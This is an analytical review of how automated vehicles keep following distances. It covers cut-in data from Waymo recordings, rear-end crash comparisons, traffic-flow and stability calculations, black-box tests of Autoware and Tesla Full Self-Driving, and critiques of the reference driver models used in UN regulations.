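*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026) compared how closely people cut in front of automated cars and human drivers. It used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings in which a Waymo car tracks everything around it. From 25,906 recordings on highways and main roads, software identified 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of other vehicles within 75 metres of it. Both groups came from the same recordings, so the roads and traffic were similar, but the cut-ins were not matched one to one.

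| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap left behind the newcomer | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds (40–65 km/h) | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Share of gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Share of gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the newcomer | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

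People left about two metres less space in front of the Waymo car than in front of human drivers, even at similar speeds. The overall difference looks larger when measured in time. Dividing the median gaps by the approximate speeds of the vehicles behind gives about 0.6 seconds for the Waymo car and 1.0 seconds for human drivers. But the shortest gaps were less common in front of the Waymo car.

A car that cuts in at a higher speed is pulling away from the car behind, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe this higher speed as a higher closing speed. In 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the gap wasn't closing at the moment of entry. If the car that cut in stayed 6.9 km/h faster, the gap would grow by 32.5 metres in 17 seconds, even if the car behind didn't brake. The danger comes when the car in front then slows down. In one case the researchers replayed, it braked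 and the gap shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 metres, and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo car had slowed enough.

In about 65 hours of recordings, somebody cut in front of the Waymo car about every five or six minutes. If each cut-in delays the car by a second, the total delay is about 11 seconds an hour. Research recordings may not be typical of ordinary driving, but cut-ins would have to be many times more frequent to be a good reason for keeping a short gap.

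The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe what drivers intended, that the data come from a few American cities, and that traffic may be denser around some of the human-driven vehicles. They also point out that Waymo's cars keep longer gaps, which may create the space that people move into. If so, the result would reflect how Waymo's cars drive as much as what people think of them. The exact distances are also doubtful. The median smallest distance during a lane change was 12.1 metres, longer than the median gap at entry, which can't be right if both were bumper-to-bumper distances as the paper defines them. The same discrepancy appears in the human-driven group, so the comparison between the groups may still be valid.

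### Whether people take advantage

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may take advantage of a car they expect to give way, and others may have learned that it brakes reliably, so they feel safe leaving a shorter gap.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch field test in which 18 men drove their own cars around a Toyota Prius. To isolate the effect of expectations, the same professional driver drove the Prius the same way in every run, but in some runs it carried a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The participants waited at a side road and lowered a hand when they would no longer pull out in front of it. They were willing to accept smaller gaps when they thought the car was driving itself. Those who then read that the car was very safe and predicted other people's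 behaviour accurately left an average headway of 1.3 seconds when pulling in after overtaking it, compared with 1.7 seconds before anyone had received information.

The sticker made no clear difference to how closely participants followed the Prius. Alhuraish and colleagues cite the test as evidence of shorter following headways, but it found shorter headways only after overtaking. Soni and colleagues suggest that people leave a smaller gap when they are in front of the automated car because they expect it to maintain the gap, whereas they are responsible for the gap when they are behind it. This explanation is plausible, but their satellite positioning was accurate only to about four metres, which may have hidden a small effect on following.

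Other studies have found shorter headways behind automated cars. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews several of them. Using Waymo data, Wen and colleagues found average headways of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020), ten people followed an automated car. When the car was recognisably automated, those who trusted the technology stayed closer and sceptics stayed further back, but nobody changed their following distance when it looked ordinary. In Reddy and colleagues' own simulator experiment, people stopped about 1.5 metres closer behind a car that looked automated, but the effect on headway while moving was not statistically significant.

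The leading car's behaviour could explain much of why people follow automated cars more closely, without any change in their attitude. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, examined data from Lyft's automated cars and identified three other causes of shorter headways. The recordings captured people at different stages of following, automated cars varied less in how they drove, and their average driving style differed from that of human drivers. If a leading car rarely changes speed abruptly, people may stay closer behind it without noticing what kind of car it is.

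Drivers may also copy the gaps that other cars keep. Reddy and colleagues describe two simulator studies in which drivers couldn't tell which cars were automated. In one, the automated cars kept short headways, and drivers surrounded by them followed at 1.35 seconds, compared with 2.09 seconds in ordinary traffic. In the other, the automated cars kept long headways, and drivers on the main highway lengthened theirs from 3 to 3.5 seconds. But near the slip roads, where traffic was denser, drivers' headways fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds. Caution might spread through traffic, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

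The argument that people will exploit cautious cars comes from game theory. Millard-Ball made it in 2018 about pedestrians, and Alhuraish and colleagues apply it to drivers. Suppose that cutting in gains a driver an amount G if the car behind makes room and costs C if it doesn't, and that the car makes room with probability p. Cutting in pays when

pG > (1 − p)C

If being refused is 20 times as bad as succeeding is good, cutting in is worthwhile only when the chance that the other driver gives way is above 95 per cent. A human driver who closes the gap one time in ten is therefore enough to deter people from trying. If an automated car always gives way, cutting in is worthwhile however bad a refusal would be.

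On this reasoning, refusing one cut-in in 20 would be just enough to deter such drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated vehicles should vary their behaviour a little for this reason, without compromising collision avoidance. That condition is difficult to meet in car following, because refusing means closing up on someone who has already begun to move over. Refusing also saves only about a second. The deterrent would work only if drivers noticed the refusals and remembered which cars had made them. A cautious car does better to let people in, at least while the gaps they take mostly reopen.

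### Why other vehicles hit automated cars from behind

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) contains the newest comparison of rear-end crashes. American companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the road-safety regulator, and Jang compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 79 per cent of them Waymo's, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Companies have to report even light bumps, so Jang limited the rear-end comparison to crashes with a notable injury, a towed vehicle or an inflated airbag.

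In those crashes, an automated car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one, because almost every rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who gets hit. Jang took the roles from the companies' structured reports, not their written accounts. A language model given the written accounts identified only seven of 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead, apparently because it followed the company's framing.

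This is good evidence that automated cars seldom run into the people ahead. Similarly, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) judged in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* that Waymo's cars follow other vehicles much more safely than human drivers do, on measures that included headway. But a ratio can be low either because a car rarely hits others or because others often hit it. Jang's method assumes that the number of times other vehicles hit a car reflects how much it drives, and checking that assumption requires figures for crashes per mile.

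Mileage figures are available mainly for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, notes that other companies publish few or no figures and that no national rule requires them to. Its own study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had in the same areas and years, according to Jang. Over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers had in the same areas.

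Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 78 serious Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them (62 per cent), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This share is high partly because other kinds of crash have become rarer. Jang reports that *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found that crashes between vehicles at junctions had fallen the most.

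Suppose being hit from behind also accounted for 62 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, which occur at 18 per cent of the human rate. As a rough estimate, Waymo's cars would then be hit from behind in injury crashes at about 11 per cent of the rate at which human drivers have injury crashes of all kinds. That would be more often than human drivers are hit from behind only if such crashes made up less than 11 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, which seems unlikely because rear-end crashes are among the most common kinds.

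Hard or unexpected braking can't explain most of the junction crashes that Understanding AI counted. In 24 of the 48 crashes from behind, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where other drivers should expect a stationary car. It was moving in another 13, where braking is a more plausible cause. An earlier study of automated vehicles' crashes, which Reddy and colleagues cite, did attribute crashes to sudden braking, for example when a pedestrian crossed and the driver behind noticed too late.

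Jang looks for signs of a braking problem in the share of cars that were stationary when hit from behind. The share was 52 per cent for automated cars and 65 per cent for human-driven ones, so Jang finds no evidence that unusual stopping inflates the number of hits. This check is weak because when a car brakes hard and the driver behind reacts late, they can collide while both cars are still moving, which would lower the stationary share. It would help to know how hard each automated car was braking in the last few seconds before the crash, and how closely the other driver had been following. The companies probably have much of this data in their logs.

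### What a longer headway costs the road

On an empty road, a long headway delays nobody else. In a full lane, each vehicle takes up its headway, T, plus the time that its own length, L, takes to pass at speed v. The number of vehicles per hour is therefore

3600/(T + L/v)

With five-metre vehicles at 30 m/s, a one-second headway gives about 3,090 vehicles an hour and a two-second headway about 1,660. A four-second headway, which Florida's and Texas's driving manuals recommend, would reduce the flow to about 860.

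A few cautious cars make much less difference, because flow depends on the average headway. If every vehicle keeps 1.65 seconds, the lane carries about 1,980 vehicles an hour. If a tenth of them switch to two seconds, it carries about 1,940, a loss of 2 per cent. At three seconds, the loss would be 7 per cent, and some systems have kept even longer headways in track and simulation tests. Drivers behind a cautious car may offset part of this loss by following more closely. Wen and colleagues' averages suggest that they follow 0.15 seconds closer than they would behind a human driver, which would recover nearly half of the 0.35 seconds that the car added, but at slightly more risk to themselves.

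The stopping-distance rule requires more headway at higher speeds. By the Highway Code's formula, a car needs about 89 metres to stop from 30 m/s and 27 metres from 15 m/s. A lane in which every car kept that distance would carry about 1,150 vehicles an hour at the higher speed and 1,670 at the lower one. Heavy traffic would therefore have to slow down to fit.

Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway 'pipeline' capacity in the context of legal standards*, examine how much traffic a freeway could carry if automated cars obeyed American law, which generally requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Human drivers routinely break that rule. Le Vine and colleagues argue that a company whose software did the same would face more legal risk than any individual driver, because its code would show that it had chosen the short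 gap. Under their baseline assumptions, a freeway of automated cars that obeyed the rule could still carry more traffic at full speed than one of human drivers, but speeds would fall more steeply as the road filled.

Le Vine and colleagues' calculation covers a lane with only automated cars, all with the same abilities. They also examined how vulnerable such cars would be to cut-ins, because human drivers would move into the gaps. The earlier estimates they list varied greatly with the method and assumptions. One put automated traffic at 1,800 vehicles per lane per hour and another at 2,200, while a third was a headway of only 0.66 seconds, calculated from assumed speeds, braking rates and delays. Claims that automation will relieve congestion often depend on shorter headways than a careful human driver would accept.

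### Damping or amplifying a traffic wave

Heavy traffic can stop and start without any accident or roadworks. One driver slows slightly, the next slows a little more, and someone far behind stops. The disturbance may or may not grow, depending on how each car responds to the one ahead.

A simple controller shows the conditions. Let the car's acceleration be

α(s − s₀ − vT) + β(u − v)

where s is the gap, s₀ is the gap at a standstill, and u and v are the leader's and follower's speeds. The number α sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and β how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. If the leader's speed rises and falls slightly in a regular rhythm, the follower's speed does too. The follower's changes are no larger than the leader's, whatever the rhythm, if

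αT² + 2βT ≥ 2

The table uses α = 0.2 and a leader whose speed varies by 1 m/s either way every 24 seconds.

| Headway, T | β | αT² + 2βT | Variation after one car | Variation after 12 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.06 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.89 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.97 m/s | 0.68 m/s |

The disturbance doubles over 12 cars with a one-second headway and a weak response to speed differences, but falls to a quarter at two seconds. A longer headway helps because the car can let the gap shrink for a moment instead of braking at once. A stronger response to speed differences also helps because the car starts to slow before the gap is much too short. If other drivers behaved as in the first row and automated cars as in the second, about one car in three would have to be automated to stop the disturbance from growing.

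The equation leaves out delay, and delay makes amplification more likely. Commercial adaptive cruise controls can take about as long to respond as human drivers, so setting a long following distance doesn't guarantee smooth traffic behind the car. Drivers who cut in also interfere with the damping, because they take up the spare distance and prompt the car to slow down.

Where a car lengthens its headway also matters. In simulations by Treiber and colleagues, longer headways on a single stretch of road created bottlenecks. If a whole fleet doubled its following distance at the same icy bridge, it could create a queue there in busy traffic. The cars should still keep their distance on ice, but they should begin to open their gaps well before the bridge so that nobody has to brake hard at it.

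### Taking account of the people behind

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a distance, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can give that driver's risk less weight. This is sensible because a car has far more control over the gap in front than the gap behind, and because drivers would have a reason to tailgate if it made other cars speed up.

A careful driver should still consider the people in a car that follows too closely. Its driver may be nervous or new to driving rather than reckless, and any passengers may have had no say in how closely it follows. Members of the public who described careful drivers to British researchers mentioned consideration and braking in plenty of time. Britain's draft Principle 6, which covers risk to all road users, would also be hard to satisfy with a planner that ignored the car behind.

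Protecting the driver behind usually requires more caution towards the vehicle ahead. Suppose three cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the middle one is automated. The last car follows it at 27 metres, and its driver takes 1.6 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and the automated car reacts in half a second. With a gap of 34 metres to the front car, the automated car would have to brake at 6 m/s² to avoid it, and the last car would hit the automated car at a relative speed of about 35 km/h. With a gap of 59 metres, the automated car could brake at 4.5 m/s², and the last car would stop with about four metres to spare. The extra 25 metres would therefore prevent the collision from behind, even though the automated car could avoid the front car without them.

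A planner that accounted for the driver behind would have to track that vehicle and estimate how late its driver might react. It couldn't learn this from simulated traffic that never responds, because sudden braking there causes either a collision that a real driver would have avoided or no consequence at all. The planner would add the risk of being hit from behind to its cost function, but keep its minimum distance in front regardless of that risk. When someone followed closely, it would ease off to lengthen its gap to the car ahead, brake earlier and more gently, and take longer to restore the gap after another car cut in. A tailgater would gain no time from any of these responses. The planner would need to ease off slowly, though, and limit how far it lengthened the gap, or an impatient driver could make it drive very slowly on the motorway.

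Engineers would also have to judge the planner by how it affects other drivers. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) proposes measuring how safe other drivers feel, how they perceive the car's behaviour, how much effort it demands of them and whether the manoeuvre succeeds. The study tried this with 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator, who merged with each other and with a planner that predicts human reactions. Drivers crashed in about 3 per cent of trials with the planner and 1 per cent with each other, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants thought all the other cars had human drivers, so they responded only to how the cars drove. The same setup would suit car following, with a person in the car behind pressing a button whenever the automated car's braking felt unsafe.

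## Testing whether a system follows as a careful driver would

Outsiders rarely see the code or data behind a car's following distance, but they can put another vehicle in front of the car and measure how the car responds. They can then compare the measurements with the range of human driving or with a reference driver model, which is meant to simulate a careful human driver. Researchers have published procedures for both comparisons, and some have begun to check whether the reference models are careful.

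### A black-box test from Michigan

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan set out a test that an independent body could run on any automated vehicle. Testers control the traffic around the vehicle and record how it responds, without seeing its software. The first part works like a driving exam covering 14 skills, and the second puts the vehicle into simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

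In the car-following exercise, the lead vehicle stands still and the vehicle under test stops behind it. The lead vehicle then pulls away, holds a steady speed until the gap settles, and brakes to a stop. Testers vary how quickly the lead vehicle accelerates, how fast it cruises and how hard it brakes.

They choose these values by difficulty, which they grade against human braking, as they do for cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases, where braking at less than 0.26 m/s² would prevent a collision, and infeasible ones, which need more than 7.06 m/s², their figure for the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Of the remaining cases, those that need up to 1.91 m/s² are low-risk, those that need up to 4.03 m/s² are medium-risk, and the rest are high-risk. This produced 40 cases for following. Testers run each case three times, and the system fails the competency if it collides even once.

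The lead vehicle never braked harder than 7 m/s² in these tests. The middle case of the safe-distance formula allows for 8 m/s², so a system that passes every test still hasn't been tested on the hardest emergency stops.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level of 95 per cent to a pass. They assume that a vehicle which passes one case would also pass similar ones, and that an easy case covers a wider range of similar cases than a hard one. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the 95 per cent depends on that assumption being right. A cruder calculation avoids the assumption by treating the 40 cases as a random draw. Passing all of them would then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 7 per cent, which is enough to catch a bad system but not to tell a good one from an excellent one.

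### Five zones from aggressive to ultra-conservative

A vehicle may avoid every collision by one metre or by fifty, so the researchers also use four car-following measures to sort each run into one of five zones.

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in moving off after the leader | under 0.3 s | 0.3–0.8 s | 0.8–2.0 s | 2.0–3.5 s | over 3.5 s |
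| Smallest headway while cruising | under 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 0.9–2.2 s | 2.2–3.0 s | over 3.0 s |
| Gap when braking begins | under 2 m | 2–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | over 15 m |
| Gap once both have stopped | collision | 0–1 m | 1–3 m | 3–5 m | over 5 m |

Outside sources support all the headway boundaries. About one human headway in 40 is shorter than 0.5 seconds, German law treats anything under 0.9 seconds as dangerous, adaptive cruise control settings fit within the normal zone, and driving manuals recommend 3 seconds. The researchers chose all the boundaries for the gap when braking begins themselves, and call them engineering calibrations. They based the normal zones for moving off and for the final gap on how drivers behave in queues at traffic lights, and chose most of the other limits for these two measures themselves.

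Even the headway zones mix different kinds of standards. A car that follows at exactly 0.9 seconds counts as normal, while a driver who obeys the Highway Code's advice for wet roads counts as ultra-conservative. The labels compare a car with ordinary traffic, so they can't be used to decide how cautious it should be.

The boundaries in metres also suit only town driving. The vehicle in these tests travelled at up to 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), a speed from which it can stop within 15 metres by braking at 2.3 m/s². Stopping within 15 metres from 30 m/s would take 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage, yet a driver who began braking at 16 metres would still count as ultra-conservative in the same table. A motorway version could grade how hard the car still needs to brake instead of the distance it has left.

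### Autoware behind a leading vehicle

Liu and colleagues tried the test on Autoware.Universe, the current version of Autoware, in a simulation of the university's test track in daylight and good weather. It completed all 120 following runs without a collision. Its smallest headway while cruising in each run ranged from 5.54 to 9.40 seconds, with a median of 8.51. At 5 m/s, a headway of 8.51 seconds is a gap of about 43 metres, while UN Regulation 157 would require about 6 metres. A lane of cars keeping the 8.51-second headway at that speed would carry fewer than 400 vehicles an hour.

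Autoware's delays in moving off were more ordinary, at 1.9 to 2.9 seconds. On this measure, 104 of the 120 runs were conservative and 16 were normal. Autoware began to brake with 17 to 60 metres to spare, and stopped 7.42 to 7.75 metres behind the leader whether the leader had braked at 0.3 or 7 m/s². A range of only 33 centimetres across such different stops suggests that the software is set to aim for a fixed distance, which is very cautious.

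The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it. The results therefore show how Autoware plans and brakes once it has the position of the vehicle ahead, but not how soon it would detect that vehicle slowing down in low sun.

Liu and colleagues recognise that a vehicle can be too cautious for the traffic and the drivers behind it, but they pass or fail it on collisions alone. Taken literally, this rule would let a vehicle pass the car-following exercise without ever moving off behind the leader. The exercise also has no car behind the vehicle under test, so it can't show whether sudden braking would endanger anyone following. To match what the British workshops meant by careful and competent, the pass mark would need an upper limit on headway as well as a ban on collisions.

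### The same software in other situations

Autoware also had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs. To grade these, the researchers calculate the smallest time to collision that an instant response would have left, A, and the one that a driver with a 1.5-second delay would have left, B. If the smallest time to collision in the real run is M, the score is

(ln A − ln M)/(ln A − ln B)

Suppose A is four seconds and B is one. A vehicle that gets down to two seconds scores 0.5, within the normal range of 0 to 1. A vehicle is ultra-conservative if it scores below −0.5, which here means always staying above eight seconds. Autoware was ultra-conservative on this measure in 98 of the 108 runs.

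Autoware's braking was less reassuring. The cut-ins required anything from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s², but it averaged between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run. It usually braked much harder than it needed to. In the run that required 4.88, it still averaged about 2 and lost four-fifths of its gap to the vehicle ahead. It avoided a collision, perhaps because it braked harder than its average at the critical moment. A system that brakes equally hard for every cut-in will look careful in a test made up mostly of easy ones.

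When a vehicle in the next lane strayed towards Autoware's path, the researchers rated Autoware aggressive in 51 per cent of 108 runs, including 36 of the 45 high-risk runs but none of the 30 low-risk ones. The rating depends mainly on how much of the original lengthwise gap remained at the closest point, and the researchers chose the boundary of one fifth themselves. Judged by time to collision, only 9 runs were aggressive and 71 were ultra-conservative. A more lenient boundary on the gap would not remove the finding, because in 31 runs (29 per cent) Autoware's front passed the other vehicle's rear, leaving the two partly side by side.

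Another test placed a stationary vehicle at an angle, partly in the lane. Autoware stopped for it in two-thirds of the runs, nearly always more than five metres short. In the other runs it drove past without stopping, with as little as 24 centimetres to spare, and these count as passes because there was no collision.

Autoware did much worse in some of the eight competencies it failed. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs, and collided with vehicles turning left across its path in 56 per cent. When an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, it collided in 71 per cent of runs and never steered aside.

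To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic. The simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres common so that enough crashes occur, then corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose a driver swerves into the next lane once in 10,000 opportunities. If the simulator makes this happen once in ten, it counts each crash that follows as a thousandth of a crash. The corrected estimate was about one crash every 330 miles, or about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulated human drivers crashed almost exactly as often as real ones in Michigan, but this agreement was partly a result of the researchers tuning the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics. Even if the true human rate were ten times as high as official records show, Autoware would crash about 100 times as often as people do.

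Some of Autoware's failures, such as never steering round an oncoming vehicle, look more like a lack of ability than a lack of caution. Others look more like a missing disposition. At roundabouts where it had the right of way, it did not respond to drivers who were clearly about to push in until they had entered its path, whereas a careful driver would have given way. Autoware is one open-source system, and the researchers say it may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's, so the gap between its caution behind a lead vehicle and its behaviour elsewhere may be unusually large. Still, its failures show that a long headway does not imply general caution.

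On a test track, the researchers also tested a real car, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. It passed all ten cases, which were run at about 20 mph. In five, a dummy vehicle turned left across its path, and in the other five, a child-sized dummy crossed away from a crosswalk. None of the cases involved following another vehicle, and Tesla has since released version 14. Passing all five cases of one type is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent for that type. The trial can show only that the method works on a real car, which is how Liu and colleagues present it.

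### Comparing a system with a model driver

Engineers use a reference driver model to find out whether a careful person could have avoided a particular crash. They put the model and the self-driving system through the same simulated emergency. If the model avoids a collision, the crash counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157 offers two such models as guidance for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas and colleagues, who developed one of the models, describe using such models to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones.

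The other model, which the regulation calls Performance model 1, is better described as a threshold model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, explain how it handles a cut-in. It does not react to a car in the next lane that stays within 37.5 centimetres of the middle of that lane. Once the car moves further than that, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds for moving to the brake. It then brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds, with deceleration rising to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

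This produces late, hard braking. If the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and the newcomer at 20 m/s, the model does not brake until the gap is under 20 metres, and the gap then shrinks by about 9.5 metres before their speeds match. It avoids the crash, but the people in the British workshops who wanted patience and braking in plenty of time would hardly have called it careful.

Because the delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds, the model also does worse when the other driver moves over faster. If a car 1.8 metres wide moves sideways at 0.5 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model can first brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over.

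Mattas and colleagues' Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both vehicles are heading and checks whether their paths will meet. It uses fuzzy logic to rate how unsafe the situation is, from 0 to 1. Unless a crash is imminent, braking rises in proportion to that rating, up to 4 m/s², so a rating of 0.5 gives 2 m/s². If a crash is imminent, the limit rises to 6 m/s². This is closer to a cautious disposition because the braking can start early and grows with the danger.

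Waymo compares its cars with a model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that its response time comes from human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. It follows a straight line:

response time = α + β × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to build up, so the model reacts faster to a sudden danger than to a gradual one. Waymo makes the test stricter or more lenient by changing α, which is much like choosing a quicker or slower person from the population. At 30 m/s, reducing α by 0.3 seconds makes the model respond nine metres sooner. Waymo compares its own system with the model on the number of collisions and the number likely to injure someone. The method is more realistic than a fixed delay, but Waymo chooses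 α for a test of its own cars, so an outsider would want to know the value and the reasons for it.

A test of responses can also pass a system that follows too closely. Suppose a system follows at 27 metres, or 0.9 seconds, at 30 m/s, and the leader makes an emergency stop. If both cars brake equally hard, a system that reacts in half a second stops 12 metres behind the leader. If the engineers start the threshold model from the same gap, its simulated car travels 34.5 metres before it brakes, and it hits the leader. The crash would then count as unpreventable, and the system would seem to have done better than a careful driver. If the model starts from 60 metres, its car stops with about 25 metres to spare. Engineers therefore need to start the model from the gap a careful driver would have kept. They have to get that gap from another source, because neither UN model is meant to control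 a car in uneventful traffic.

### Are the model drivers careful?

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on real near-crashes recorded in SHRP2, an American naturalistic driving study with more than 3,000 volunteers. They and an earlier team narrowed 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of which had ended in a crash, to 38 near-crashes. They dropped cases with poor video, cases where the driver steered instead of braking, and cases where distraction had played a part.

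The researchers reconstructed each event from the video, removed the real driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed. Each model then took over when it triggered braking, while the other vehicle repeated its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The journal version, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025), adds a count of early and late responses, shown here with the other main results.

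| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later, without crashing | 24 events | 10 events |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 events | none |
| Never braked | 4 events | none |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 35% | 71% |

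Sixty-three per cent of the real drivers braked while the other car was still in its own lane, and none of them crashed. The threshold model crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

The case against the threshold model is the stronger of the two. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, about twice the share among American licence holders, and all of them had got into a near-crash. The researchers think they were probably average drivers or a little worse. A model of a careful driver should respond sooner than they did, but this one usually responded later. With only three crashes in 24 events, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent, but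 the delays appeared in most of the events.

The same reasoning partly justifies the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking. If the real drivers were no better than average, a careful driver should brake earlier than they did, and many people think being careful means anticipating. The model's timing is harder to justify in some events. In five, it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found that, in everyday traffic, the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the line. A system that did this on a busy motorway would keep slowing unnecessarily, at some risk to the people behind.

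The two faults would distort a safety test in opposite directions. If the model reacts too late, crashes that people can avoid are classed as unpreventable, so an unsafe system may pass. An oversensitive model can avoid crashes that no person could, because it was already slowing down for a harmless wobble, and a system could then fail for not doing the same. Regulators who want a careful standard may prefer to err on the strict side, but they should know which fault their model has.

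All 38 events were cut-ins, which Olleja and colleagues chose because the data were available and because cut-ins are harder to model than a leader braking in the same lane. Their results don't show how either model performs in plain car following, where nobody has to guess whether the other driver is changing lanes.

The journal version suggests giving the models a measure of urgency. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, repeats the criticism and offers a partial remedy, which is to define the start of a lane change by the other car's sideways speed as well as its position. The car in the earlier example, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s, would stand out as soon as it started to move. The thesis also gives a reason not to base standards for driver assistance only on what people do. Drivers respond much more to closing in on the car ahead than to being close to it. They look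 away from the road less often and more briefly as the time to collision falls, but they hardly change how they glance away when the time gap is short.

*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) applied the Fuzzy Safety Model to driver assistance systems that changed lanes in live traffic, using the model to represent the driver behind. The study also checked each lane change against the critical distance in UN Regulation 171. That distance is the sum of the ground the rear car gains while its driver reacts, the ground it gains while braking, and the gap left at the end, which is set as a time. With illustrative values of 35 m/s for the rear car, 30 m/s for the assisted car, a one-second reaction, braking of 3 m/s² and a one-second gap, the critical distance is 5 + 4.2 + 30, or about 39 metres. The study also recorded how hard the driver behind actually braked. The same three checks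 would also suit a following car that slows down to reopen its gap.

### A checklist for a general disposition

To detect a cautious disposition, a tester has to compare results across tests instead of counting passes. The tester can do this by placing each result within the range of human driving. Autoware was ultra-conservative behind a leader but aggressive in half the runs beside a straying vehicle, and a tester who ran only one of these tests would have missed the mismatch. All the checks below use the same version of the software, and only the seventh changes its settings.

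1. Follow the same leader at 8, 15 and 30 m/s. If the gap stays the same in metres, the system is holding a fixed distance, and its headway shrinks as it speeds up.
2. Have the leader brake gently, firmly and as hard as it can. The system should respond early each time and brake in proportion to the need. Identical braking in every run is a bad sign.
3. Repeat the tests on a wet road, on a descent and in fog. The headway should lengthen without anyone touching a control.
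4. Let a car cut in, first with nobody behind the system's vehicle and then with someone close behind. The system should reopen the gap both times, and more gently the second time.
5. Replace the leader with a motorcycle, then with a lorry, keeping the view ahead as similar as possible. The motorcyclist should not get less room.
6. Move the danger out of the lane ahead, with a vehicle straying from the next lane, another half blocking the road and a pedestrian at the kerb. A system that stops seven metres behind a leader should not pass the others with centimetres to spare.
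7. Select the fastest driving profile, or tell the system that its passenger is late. It may change lanes more often, but it should not go below its minimum gap.
8. Add situations that the company hasn't seen in advance and that no rule is likely to cover, such as a badly tied load on the leader's roof.
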